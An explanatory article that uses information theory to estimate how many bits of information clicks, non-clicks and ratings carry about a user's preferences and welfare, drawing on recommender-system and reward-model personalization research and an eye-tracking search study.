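# How much clicks, skips, dwell times and ratings reveal about what a user wants

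## What a helper agent sees and what it is trying to learn

A helper agent is a system that acts for a person and has to infer what that person wants. Recommender systems, which pick the items for a news feed or a video home page, are a familiar example. AI assistants that schedule meetings, book flights or buy groceries are a newer one, and *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) argues that they need two-way communication with their users to settle what the goal is. Users often say very little, however. Platforms usually infer preferences from watch time, views, likes and comments, as *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) notes. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to measure, in bits, how much this behaviour can reveal about what a user wants.

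### One visit to a feed

A feed shows a user twenty items. She opens the seventh, leaves it after eight seconds and rates nothing.

The log now holds only twenty impressions, one click, nineteen non-clicks and a dwell time of eight seconds. An impression is one showing of one item to one user, whether or not she clicks it, and dwell time is how long a user spends on an item after opening it. The log doesn't record why she clicked. She may have wanted the story, found the headline absurd, or tapped it by accident. It also doesn't record whether she was glad afterwards, and eight seconds is long enough either to read a football score or to discover that an article is an advertisement. Nor does it show whether she would have preferred something the feed never showed her. Even the nineteen non-clicks may not all be rejections, since she may have stopped scrolling at the tenth item.

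Search engines have the same problem. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models how far down a results page people go, and finds that a user who stops at a given depth may have found something good or given up on the page. Neither depth nor duration alone measures a user's welfare. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, list similar ambiguities on social media: people reply to a post because it made them angry, click to find out more, and watch videos out of temptation.

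All of this is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a system logs in ordinary use and that the user did not intend as a message about her preferences. Recommender research often stores it with little detail. *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* (2026) uses a grid with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell is 1 if the user has bought or rated the item and 0 otherwise, so one-star and five-star ratings both become a 1, and items she turned down get the same 0 as items she never saw.

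### What the agent is trying to learn

How much a click reveals depends on what we are trying to learn from it. The general term for this is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the user by whatever standard the estimate uses. The choice of standard matters a lot, and people who study recommenders have chosen quite different ones.

A helper agent could try to learn an item's immediate appeal, which is how strongly the item attracts the user at the moment of choice. It could also try to learn the item's lasting value, which is how good the item turns out to be for her, as she judges it afterwards. A broader target is her welfare, or how well her life goes, including effects she feels after the interaction and judgments she makes on reflection. An item can score high on immediate appeal and badly on the other two.

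*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who watches a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. The host can't assume the opposite either, because refilling a bowl of salad may be exactly right. The paper models the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and whenever an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. System 2 is forward-looking and gets control only when system 1 does not react. The paper treats system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Immediate appeal corresponds roughly to what system 1 responds to, and lasting value to what system 2 prefers.

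An example with invented numbers, calculated using the rules of that model, shows how far the two can separate. A user wants five items per visit on average. Only those are worth anything to her, at 3 units each, and viewing any item takes time worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. If system 1 never keeps her viewing, she views 5 items and gains 10 units. If it keeps her going after 75% of items, she views 3 more on average after she has had enough, for a total of 8 items and a gain of 7. At 90% she views 14 items and gains 1. At 95% she would view 24 items and lose 9, and a user who foresees this stays away. Someone who measured only session length would record steady improvement until she stopped visiting.

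Other definitions of preference give the agent a different target. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) defines a preference as the tendency to behave consistently as if one placed value on something. By that definition, a person who finishes every bowl of chips prefers chips, and no further fact could show otherwise. The definition is reasonable for comparing rating interfaces, which was the paper's purpose, but information about preferences in this sense may not be information about welfare. A platform's own objective can be even further from welfare. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* separates users' true preferences from the preferences they reveal, and describes a platform whose utility is the sum of the revealed ones. If a group of users agree to overrate some items, they raise that sum but make their revealed preferences less accurate.

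Field studies tend to be careful to distinguish engagement from welfare. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data to estimate how much engagement the recommender adds. It does not make precise claims about consumer welfare, because different mechanisms could produce the same choices and each would have a different welfare interpretation. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) focuses more directly on the user. It defines regret as the user's loss from following a recommendation, instead of the usual measure, which is the platform's loss from making a poor one.

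Lasting value is the natural target for an agent whose job is to help, with welfare as the wider standard behind it, but neither appears in the log. Milli and colleagues therefore treat value as a hidden yes/no variable and estimate the probability of a "yes" from everything the user did. In their model of Twitter data, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. Behaviour alone could not show what the hidden variable measured, so they had to assume that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet does not value that tweet.

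### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy is the uncertainty about an unknown quantity, measured in bits. If the quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

The logarithm gives the surprise of each outcome, and entropy is the average surprise. For a fair coin, each side has probability 1/2 and a surprise of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a biased coin lands heads once in twenty tosses, the rate at which the user above opened items, heads has a surprise of 4.32 bits and tails has a surprise of 0.07 bits. The entropy is then 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits.

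Bits can also be understood as yes/no questions. Suppose a visitor wants news with probability 1/2, sport with probability 1/4, and music or cooking with probability 1/8 each. Asking "news?", then "sport?", then "music?", and stopping at a yes, takes 1.75 questions on average, and the entropy H is also 1.75 bits. The two numbers aren't always equal, but the best series of questions takes between H and H + 1 questions on average.

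Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Writing U for the user's utility and Y for a signal such as a click,

I(U; Y) = H(U) − H(U | Y)

where H(U | Y) is the uncertainty about U that remains, on average, after the agent has seen Y. The same quantity has a second form, which Kluver and colleagues apply to ratings:

I(U; Y) = Σ p(u, y) × log₂[ p(u, y) / (p(u) × p(y)) ]

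The second form is symmetric in U and Y, so a click reveals exactly as much about utility as utility would reveal about the click. That amount cannot exceed the entropy of the click. A yes/no signal has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so it carries at most 1 bit of information about anything.

A yes-or-no signal usually carries less than one bit, for two reasons. It may be predictable. A signal that is "no" nineteen times in twenty has only 0.29 bits of entropy, so it can't carry more than that, however accurately it tracks the user's taste. The signal may also be noisy. For example, if a user is equally likely to be glad or sorry that she opened an item, and a signal matches her verdict 80% of the time, it reduces the uncertainty about her verdict from 1 bit to 0.72, so it carries 0.28 bits. At 50% accuracy, it would carry no information.

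The word "average" in the definition also matters, because a single surprising click can leave an agent less certain even when it is working correctly. An agent starts with a prior, its beliefs about the user before it sees the feedback, and moves to a posterior, its beliefs afterwards. Suppose (another calculated example) that the prior gives a 10% chance that she likes opera, and that she clicks on an opera item with probability 0.9 if she likes opera and 0.1 if she doesn't. A click raises the chance that she likes opera to 50%, and the agent's uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The more common non-click lowers the chance to about 1% and the uncertainty to roughly 0.1 bits. Averaged over both outcomes, the signal carries 0.21 bits.

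### Two rules for adding and processing signals

The data-processing inequality says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If Z depends on U only through Y, then

I(U; Z) ≤ I(U; Y)

Turning star ratings into 1s and 0s can lose information about the user, and no later calculation on the 1s and 0s can recover it. Similarly, an engagement score that a platform computes from a click log contains no more information about the user than the log did. A better algorithm may make more use of the information in the log. It may also use data from millions of other users, which improves the prior but doesn't add information to the user's own clicks.

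The inequality also applies before anything is logged, where it is more restrictive. Suppose an item's lasting value to the user affects whether she clicks only through its immediate appeal. A click then cannot carry more bits about value than about appeal. For example, suppose appeal and value are each yes or no with even odds, whether she clicks matches appeal 90% of the time, and appeal matches value 75% of the time. The click carries 0.53 bits about appeal but only 0.12 bits about value, which it matches 70% of the time. Even a perfect reading of appeal would carry at most 0.19 bits about the item's value.

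Kluver and colleagues use the same inequality to propose a practical test, which is to ask people to rate the same item twice. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so nobody can compute how much information a rating gives about it. But if the two ratings are linked only through the underlying preference, the information that one gives about the other is a lower limit on what a rating gives about the preference. This holds only if the preference doesn't change between ratings and people don't simply repeat their first rating from memory.

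The additivity rule covers several signals together. When signals are independent given the user's utility, their joint information is at most the sum of their separate information:

I(U; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ I(U; Y₁) + … + I(U; Yₙ)

The condition means that, once her utility is fixed, the noise in one signal is independent of the noise in the others. The total can be less than the sum because signals overlap. For example, a tenth click on a football story mostly repeats what the first nine showed.

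Without the condition the rule can fail, and two signals together can carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. Suppose an app puts its thumbs-up button on the left or the right at random, and records the side the user tapped in one file and the layout in another. The user is equally likely to like or dislike the item, and she taps honestly. Each file alone carries 0 bits about her opinion, but the two together carry 1 bit. So an estimate has to treat layout, position on the page and similar circumstances as part of the signal. Dwell time needs similar care, since it exists only when there has been a click. It is safest to count the bits in the click, and then only the bits that the eight seconds add for someone who already knows about the click.

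### The steps of the estimate

1. Fix the target. This means choosing what U stands for (appeal, lasting value or welfare), how finely the agent needs to know it, and how many bits of uncertainty the prior leaves.

2. Measure each signal. Clicks, skips, dwell times and ratings each get a figure in bits per interaction, as far as possible from data about the chosen target and not from data about engagement.

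3. Divide. The bits needed, divided by the bits per interaction, give the counting bound, which is the least possible number of interactions. With 40 bits to learn and 0.1 bits per interaction (both invented), the agent needs at least 400. The bound errs on the hopeful side, because real signals overlap.

4. Check what stays hidden. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would pin it down, and some parts of lasting value may fail that test however long the log grows. For those parts the figure from the division means nothing.

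5. Change the signals or stop. The agent might ask a question, or the platform might run a survey. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the product of a daylong workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven major platforms, sees a good deal of unrealized potential in signals of this sort, along with serious obstacles in the quantity and quality of the data. Stopping makes sense once the uncertainty that remains would no longer change what the agent does for her.

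## How much there is to learn about one person

The estimate starts with what the agent has to know about the user and how precisely. The agent can't know her tastes exactly. If how much she likes jazz is a number on a continuous scale, writing it out exactly would take infinitely many digits, and so infinitely many bits.

### Three possible targets

Predicting the next click is the least demanding goal. For a user who opens one item in twenty, a perfect forecast would provide only 0.29 bits of information per impression on average. Some of that information has little to do with her, since an item's fame or its place at the top of the page can attract clicks from anyone. An agent could therefore become quite good at predicting clicks while learning very little about the user.

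Ranking the items in one catalogue is harder, because the ranking has to cover items she has never seen. If a catalogue holds 1,000 films and all orders are equally likely, her full ranking contains about 8,530 bits. Finding her ten favourites takes 78 bits, and finding her single favourite takes 10.

Nobody's taste is that arbitrary, though. Suppose each film has four known features, and her utility for a film is a weighted sum of them, with her own weights. For each pair of films, a flat cut through the origin separates the weights that favour one film from those that favour the other. A thousand films make 499,500 pairs, and that many cuts divide the four-dimensional space of weights into at most about 4 × 10¹⁶ regions, each with its own ranking. Identifying her ranking therefore takes at most about 55 bits, compared with 8,530 for an arbitrary ranking, so the number of features matters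 far more than the size of the catalogue.

Learning what makes her life go well is a much bigger job. There is no fixed catalogue of what is good for her, and it includes things that no feed offers, such as closing the app and going to bed. What the agent learns in one catalogue may also be of little use elsewhere. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) modelled individual taste in public datasets covering about 20,000 people, and examined 129 students who had each rated art, fashion and landscapes. Students who went against the usual taste in art were no more likely to do so in fashion or landscapes, though those with similar taste in one field tended to have somewhat similar taste in the others. If each area of life needed even four numbers of its own, a dozen areas would need 48.

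### Turning precision into bits

Suppose the agent's prior for one of the user's weights is a bell curve with variance s², where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The entropy of that curve is ½ log₂(2πe s²). If feedback narrows it to a bell curve with variance D, the entropy falls to ½ log₂(2πe D), and the difference is ½ log₂(s²/D). For d independent dimensions that start with the same variance,

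bits needed = (d/2) × log₂(s²/D)

Feedback that leaves an average variance of D must have supplied at least this much information, because a bell curve has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Only the ratio matters, because the units cancel. Each halving of the agent's typical error raises the minimum by one bit per dimension.

The running example is a user described by 50 dimensions and an agent that must cut the variance of each by 90%. The ratio s²/D is then 10, so each dimension takes ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits and the total is 83 bits, which would fit in eleven characters of plain text. With 15 dimensions the total is 25 bits, and with 500 it is 830. The number of interactions needed to collect 83 bits depends on the signals, which are measured in later sections.

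To see how much a 90% cut helps, suppose the agent has to pick the better of two items for a user whose utility is again a weighted sum. Without information about her, it would be right half the time. The table gives its calculated success rate, averaged over users, at several levels of precision.

| Cut in variance | Pairs ordered correctly | Bits, 15 dimensions | Bits, 50 dimensions | Bits, 500 dimensions |
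|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 7.5 | 25 | 250 |
| 75% | 83% | 15 | 50 | 500 |
| 90% | 90% | 25 | 83 | 830 |
| 99% | 97% | 50 | 166 | 1,661 |

Ranking 97% of pairs of items correctly instead of 90% takes twice as much information about the user. The extra accuracy may not be worth it, since most of the remaining mistakes involve items she likes almost equally. An agent that picks films can probably stop learning earlier than one that manages her savings.

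The formula assumes that people differ equally along every dimension, which is unlikely. In Higashi's largest set of art ratings, a single axis running from abstract to figurative accounted for 64% of the variation in raters' weights. If the other 36% fell equally on three more axes (an invented split), halving the total variance would take 1.1 bits, all describing the main axis, compared with 2 bits for four equal axes. Cutting it by 90% would take 5.7 bits instead of 6.6. In this example, the dominant axis reduces the information needed for a rough picture of someone by about 45%, but for a precise one by only about 14%.

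### How many dimensions preferences seem to have

The idea of describing a person by a few weights comes from older recommender systems, which used matrix factorization. The method, as summarized in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), uses a grid of users and items, with the user's utility for the item in each cell. Most cells are empty. The method assumes that the full grid is the product of two much thinner ones, which hold B weights for each user and B features for each item, with B far smaller than the number of users or items. The system then needs to learn only B numbers about a new user. The film site MovieLens for years required 15 ratings before it personalized anything, according to GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*. That number was a design choice, not a measurement of how complex anyone's tastes are, and GroupLens asks in the same post why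 it shouldn't be ten or five.

Researchers have since applied the idea to AI assistants. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers by how much people would like them. The usual reward model gives everyone the same scores. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, always choosing the majority's answer disappoints the 49% every time, as Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out. They propose giving each user her own weights on a shared set of scores:

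r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Bφ_B(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, each φ scores one quality of the answer, such as formality, and each w is how much this user cares about that quality. The larger the gap in r between two answers, the more likely she is to choose the higher-scoring one. Once the developers have learned the φ's from other people, the system can fit a new user's weights using only her comparisons of some pairs of answers. Bose and colleagues arrived at the same design independently, as did Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) later added a measure of how uncertain each user's weights are.

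| Source | Weights per user | Answers from a new user | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | little gain beyond 6 | 40 (15 in the human test) | mostly simulated, plus 28 volunteers |
| Bose and colleagues | chosen from a range of 2 to 50 | about 4, 9 or 50, depending on the dataset | real, except where 9 answers |
| Barreto and colleagues | 32 worked well, for 13 true features | 30 | simulated |
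| Lee and colleagues | 8 | 1 to 9 | real |
| Higashi | 4 | 10 to 20 | real |

These numbers don't directly measure how many dimensions a person's taste has. The four dimensions in Higashi's model were a setting. The model did capture some of people's taste, since 20 ratings of faces raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.59 to 0.62, and 100 ratings of artworks raised it from 0.43 to 0.55. But a correlation of 0.55 still leaves about 70% of the variation in ratings unexplained. Some of that variation is noise, and some may be taste that four numbers can't represent.

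Simulated users are useful because we know how much there is to learn about them. Barreto and colleagues defined each user by whether they like or dislike each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. That makes 8,192 possible users, or 13 bits if all are equally likely. Ten yes/no answers carry at most 10 bits, and with ten answers the model predicted new users' choices about 70% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each simulated user two traits drawn from seven attributes, which makes 84 possible users, or 6.4 bits. The dimensions they recovered, such as formal versus informal, closely resembled the attributes they had put in. This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how many attributes a real person has.

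Evidence from real users is thinner and partly conflicting. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 15 comparisons each. In later comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Results on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from about 1,500 people around the world, are less clear. Bose and colleagues report that, with about four answers from each new user, their method predicts 71% of choices, against 61% for a reward model that treats everyone alike. When Lee and colleagues ran the same method on PRISM with a different underlying language model, it predicted 59.7%, against 60.2% for a model that treats everyone alike, and their own method reached only 61.6%. Because the results depend so much on the setup, the eight weights that Lee and colleagues use for PRISM are weak evidence that its users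 differ in eight ways.

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper describing her tastes and suggests that 15 dimensions may be reasonable for many product categories. The paper presents 15 as a plausible value, not a finding. It seems sensible for ranking one catalogue. The 50 in the standing example leaves room for more of a person's life, and 500 shows what happens if 50 is still far too few.

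### Why fitted dimensions can miss parts of welfare

Dimensions fitted to clicks or ratings can only reflect differences that show up in that data. If two people open the same videos at midnight and only one regrets it, their rows in the log are identical, so matrix factorization gives them identical weights, however many factors it uses. If welfare depends on 50 weights but clicks depend on only 10 of them, 10 factors are enough to reproduce every click, and the click data can't reveal the other 40 weights.

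Even a difference between people that affects the signals may not be counted. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain beyond six dimensions, but they note that extra dimensions capture more nuance and need more answers to estimate. People may well differ in a seventh way that 40 answers are too few to measure.

The choice of participants and questions also matters. *MixDPO* (2026) compares such datasets and links the observable disagreement to the size and make-up of the group and the range of prompts. PRISM has over 1,500 participants and deliberately includes conversations about values and controversies. A widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic relies on about 115 people and doesn't include details of who judged each sample, so researchers can't use it to study how groups differ. If a dataset has no questions about religion, for example, religious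 differences are unlikely to appear as a dimension.

Pooling everyone's answers can also hide differences between people. Barreto and colleagues took features from a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters, and fitted a separate set of weights on those features for each new user. This did no better than a model with no personalization, probably because pooled training keeps the qualities most people agree about, while opposing preferences about other qualities cancel out.

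The count can also be too high. Some factors fitted to clicks may reflect thumbnails or page layout rather than welfare, and 32 learned features worked well for simulated users who had only 13. But a few useless dimensions mostly waste some data, while an agent that is missing a dimension cannot represent what it is getting wrong.

### What data from other people saves, and whom it costs

In the formula, s² is the variance before the user has done anything. An agent that already has data on many other people can start with a smaller s². If that data cuts the variance of each of the 50 dimensions to a quarter of its original value, reaching the same final precision takes ½ log₂ 2.5 = 0.66 bits per dimension. The agent then needs 33 bits from the user instead of 83, because the other people's data has already provided 50.

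Lee and colleagues tested how much such a prior helps by replacing the one their system had learned from other users with a generic bell curve. Accuracy on new users fell from 95.1% to 91.4% on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, and from 61.6% to 60.3% on PRISM. On PRISM, their system's lead over its closest competitor was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had given only one answer, which makes sense because a prior matters most when there is little other data. Personalizing without a good prior can even be worse than not personalizing. In the same tests on PersonalLLM, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues predicted 94.4% of choices for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new ones, below the 90.5% of a model that treats everyone alike.

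A good prior needs data from many people. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between a reward model's error on the whole population and its error in training. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero no matter how many questions each rater answers. It goes to zero as more raters are added. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is lowest when each answer comes from a newly sampled person.

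Demographic data looks like a poor substitute. Higashi's four numbers predicted how much a rater liked abstract art very well, but they did not encode the rater's age, sex or interest in art. In a set of face ratings, the numbers identified which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, a person belonged to with 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. If age and sex are this loosely related to taste, knowing them won't narrow the prior much.

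All of these savings depend on the user being fairly typical. In Higashi's main art dataset, 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population on the abstract–figurative axis, so the average taste points in the wrong direction for them. The ratings formed a single hump with a tail that crossed the midpoint, so these raters weren't a separate type that an agent could learn to recognize. Across all the axes together, 9.6% of the raters in that dataset had weights that pointed broadly against the population's, compared with 3.1% of the students in Japan and China who rated some of the same works. An agent that learns its prior from one group can therefore badly misjudge how common exceptions are in another.

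A narrow prior can leave the agent substantially wrong about an unusual user. The agent's estimate is a weighted average of its prior and the evidence from her behaviour. In the example with the quarter-sized variance, the prior still makes up 40% of the estimate when the agent reaches its target precision, compared with 10% under the original, wider prior. Suppose her true weight lies three standard deviations from the centre of the narrow prior (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance). The agent's estimate will then fall short by 40% of that distance on average, which is nearly twice the standard deviation the agent attaches to its own estimate. The agent would still stop learning about her at that point, because it had reached its target precision.

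This problem affects most users. If 50 independent dimensions each follow a bell curve, more than nine in ten people are over two standard deviations from the average on at least one of them. The agent can protect these people by keeping its prior wide, but then it has to collect all 83 bits from each user.

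## How many bits a click carries

An impression ends with a click or without one, so its entropy limits what an agent can learn from it. If users click on 4% of impressions, the entropy of each is

0.04 × log₂(1/0.04) + 0.96 × log₂(1/0.96) = 0.24 bits

That is the most such an impression can reveal, on average, about an item's appeal, its lasting value or anything else.

### Click rates and ceilings

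The 4% rate is an illustration, and real rates can be far higher. *CTR-Sink* (2025), a paper on predicting clicks, uses a Chinese-language industrial log of about 100 million impressions shown to about 700,000 users, who clicked on 33.44% of them. At that rate, an impression can carry up to 0.92 bits.

Click rates also depend on which items a platform counts. *Beyond Independent Predictions* (2026) separates the items in a displayed list from those the user is exposed to, and calculates the click-through rate over the exposed items only. Suppose a platform lists 100 items, 40 of them reach the screen, and the user clicks on 4. Her click rate is 4% of the listed items but 10% of those that reached the screen. The first rate gives a ceiling of about 24 bits for the whole list, and the second gives about 19 bits for the 40 items. The difference of about 5 bits is what her clicks reveal about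 which items reached the screen, which has little to do with what she thinks of them.

If a user must pick exactly one film from a row of ten, and each is equally likely beforehand, her choice has an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. Ten separate impressions with a 10% click rate could carry at most 4.7 bits in total. The forced choice carries less because the clicks depend on each other. Her pick determines the nine non-clicks, so they add no information.

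The 3.3-bit ceiling holds only if she is equally likely to click any of the ten films, wherever it appears in the layout. If the first film gets half of all clicks and the other nine share the rest equally, the ceiling drops to 2.6 bits, and if the first film gets 95%, it drops to 0.44 bits.

A longer list lets a click carry more information only if people look at the additional items. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) uses an eye-tracking dataset of people browsing rows of films, with one click and close to 149 non-clicks in each session. One choice from 150 films could carry at most 7.2 bits. But many of the films never appeared on the screen, and the researchers drop those before fitting their models. If only 30 had appeared, the click could carry at most 4.9 bits. The researchers also kept only sessions in which the person clicked on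 or selected a film, so one in 150 isn't the rate at which people would normally click.

### What a noisy click reveals

To see how far below its ceiling a typical impression falls, suppose a user would value 30% of the items a feed shows her, and she clicks on 6% of those and 3% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they produce a click rate close to the 4% above.

| | She clicks | She doesn't click | Total |
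|---|---|---|---|
| She would value the item | 1.8% | 28.2% | 30% |
| She would not value it | 2.1% | 67.9% | 70% |
| Total | 3.9% | 96.1% | 100% |

The information in the impression is the entropy of the click minus the entropy that remains once it is known whether she values the item. Writing H(p) for the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p,

H(0.039) = 0.2377 bits

0.3 × H(0.06) + 0.7 × H(0.03) = 0.3 × 0.3274 + 0.7 × 0.1944 = 0.2343 bits

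Whether the user clicks on an item reveals 0.0034 bits about whether she would value it, about one-seventieth of the 0.24-bit ceiling. Her clicks are hard to predict, but mostly for reasons unrelated to whether she would value the item. More than half of them land on items she wouldn't value, because there are more of those. A click therefore raises the chance that she values an item only from 30% to 46%.

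A higher click rate doesn't necessarily make the log more informative. If she became half as likely to click on items she wouldn't value, perhaps because the platform removed misleading headlines, her overall click rate would fall to 2.85% and the ceiling to 0.19 bits, but each impression would carry 0.0099 bits, nearly three times as much as before.

Better headlines could help only up to a point. Suppose she clicked on 13% of the items she would value and none of the others, which keeps the overall click rate at 3.9%. An impression would then carry 0.070 bits, still less than a third of the ceiling, because she would leave 87% of the items she would value unopened.

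### Position and trust in search results

Replacing these invented click rates with real ones requires a separate measure of which items were good. Joachims, Granka and colleagues collected one for web search in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). They asked Cornell University students to answer the same ten questions using Google, and tracked the students' eye movements to see which results they looked at before clicking. For half of the questions, the students had to find a particular web page, and for the other half a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain.

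Phase I of the study used Google's own order and produced usable eye-tracking data for 29 students. Phase II produced it for 16 more. Each Phase II participant saw one of three versions of the results page, chosen at random. The normal version kept Google's order, the swapped version exchanged the top two results, and the reversed version put the whole list in reverse order. None of the students noticed the changes. Five other people, who saw the results in random order, then ranked the summaries on the results pages by how promising they looked. For Phase II, they also ranked the full web pages.

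In Phase I, students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. The swapped version tests whether this was because Google usually puts the better result first. When the judges preferred the result in first place, 15 clicks went to that result alone and 1 to the second alone. When they preferred the result in second place, 10 clicks went to the first alone and 7 to the second alone. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, and suggest that users trust the search engine to put the best result at the top.

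Trust bias makes some clicks much more informative than others. Suppose an agent has no idea beforehand which of the top two results is better, and then sees a click on only one of them. Based on the counts for the swapped version, a click on the first result raises the chance that it is the better one to 61%, which removes 0.04 bits of uncertainty. A click on the second raises its chance to 87% and removes 0.44 bits. The average is 0.13 bits. These figures are very rough because they come from only 33 clicks, but it makes sense that a click against the order of the page is more informative than one that follows it.

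What a click reveals also depends on the other results on the page. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of the results, students clicked lower down the page, at position 4.03 on average instead of 2.66. They also clicked worse results. Judges had ranked the results on each page, with 1 as the best, and the clicked results had an average rank of 2.45, compared with 2.10 in the normal order. A click can therefore mean that a result seemed good, or only that it seemed the least bad on the page.

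### From clicks to comparisons

Because of both effects, Joachims and colleagues treat a click as a comparison between results rather than a judgment of a single result. Under their main rule, a clicked result is taken to be better than any unclicked result above it. If someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, they infer that 3 is better than 2, and that 5 is better than both 2 and 4. They infer nothing from the click on result 1, because there was nothing above it to skip.

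In Phase I these comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. When two judges both preferred one summary to another, they agreed on which was better 89.5% of the time. To convert the figures to bits, assume that either result was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, and that errors are equally common in both directions. A comparison with accuracy a then carries 1 − H(a) bits. For the clicks this gives

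1 − [0.808 × log₂(1/0.808) + 0.192 × log₂(1/0.192)] = 0.29 bits

and for a judge it gives 0.52. The study's margin of error for the clicks, 3.6 percentage points either way, corresponds to a range of about 0.23 to 0.38 bits.

| Results page | What judges compared | Clicks match judges | Bits | Judges match each other | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, Google's order | summaries | 80.8% | 0.29 | 89.5% | 0.52 |
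| Phase II, normal | summaries | 88.0% | 0.47 | | |
| Phase II, swapped | summaries | 79.6% | 0.27 | | |
| Phase II, reversed | summaries | 83.0% | 0.34 | | |
| Phase II, all versions | summaries | 83.1% | 0.34 | 82.5% | 0.33 |
| Phase II, all versions | full pages | 78.2% | 0.24 | 86.4% | 0.43 |

The 88.0% in the normal version is imprecise, with a margin of error of 9.5 points, and neither the swapped nor the reversed version differed significantly from it. The rule seems to stay accurate when the ranking gets worse, which is the main reason to prefer it to counting clicks.

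In Phase II, clicks agreed with the judges' assessments of the summaries about as often as the judges agreed with each other. This is partly because the judges agreed less than before. They now had to rank the results of all the searches a student had made for a question, and Joachims and colleagues suspect that these larger sets were harder to order. Clicks agreed less with the judges' assessments of the full pages, as one would expect if people choose what to click based on the summary.

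The rule produced 1.37 comparisons per query in Phase I. At 0.29 bits each, a search with a page of ten results provides about 0.4 bits, while a choice among ten could carry 3.3. The 0.4 figure is approximate because comparisons from the same click probably share its errors.

### Why 0.29 bits is a loose estimate

The conversion assumes that the agent was undecided beforehand, but Google's order is already evidence of which result is better. In the normal version of Phase II, the judges preferred the first result to the second in 36 of the 56 cases where they saw any difference. Ignoring this evidence can inflate the number of bits attributed to a click. Another of the study's rules, that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it, matched the judges 84.1% of the time in Phase I. But it would match them 62.4% of the time even if users always clicked the first result blindly.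 The formula would assign those blind clicks 0.04 bits, although they carry no information.

The main rule avoids this problem because every preference it produces is for a lower result over a higher one. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a preference for the higher result would be wrong, so the assumption that errors are equally common in both directions is untested.

The accuracy figures also leave out ties. Across the normal and swapped versions, the judges saw no difference between the top two results in 79 of 199 cases. An agent that reads real clicks will also extract comparisons from pairs like these, without knowing that they reveal little.

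For an agent trying to learn about one person, the study's biggest limitation is that the judges were outsiders. Suppose a student clicks on a result because she likes that site's writing, and the judges rank it lower. Her click counts as an error, although it reveals something about her. When a click matches the judges' ranking, it may reveal only which page answers the question, and every student had the same questions. It's therefore possible that none of the 0.29 bits count towards the 83 bits that describe the user in the running example. The study's figures don't measure personal information, which could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 0.29 bits.

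### What a non-click means

Most impressions end without a click, and recommender systems often treat these as rejections. *UniRank* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ranking models on five public datasets, the largest with over 700 million entries. It keeps items that users saw but didn't click on and treats them as implicit negatives. Older methods keep only the positive actions in a user's history, so the models in *UniRank* have much more to learn from.

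Each non-click is very weak evidence, though. In the 0.0034-bit example, a non-click lowers the chance that the user values the item from 30% to 29.3%. By relative entropy, one measure of how far a signal moves the agent's beliefs, a click carries 0.083 bits and a non-click 0.00015, a ratio of about 560 to 1. Non-clicks make up 96% of the impressions but supply only about 4% of the information.

Weak evidence can mislead an agent that misreads it the same way every time. Suppose a user likes two items equally and clicks on each 4% of the times she sees it. One is at the top of the page, where she always sees it, and the other is so far down that she sees it on one visit in ten. After 1,000 visits, the first has 40 clicks and the second has 4. An agent that counts every non-click as a rejection will conclude that she likes the first ten times as much, and more visits will make it more confident.

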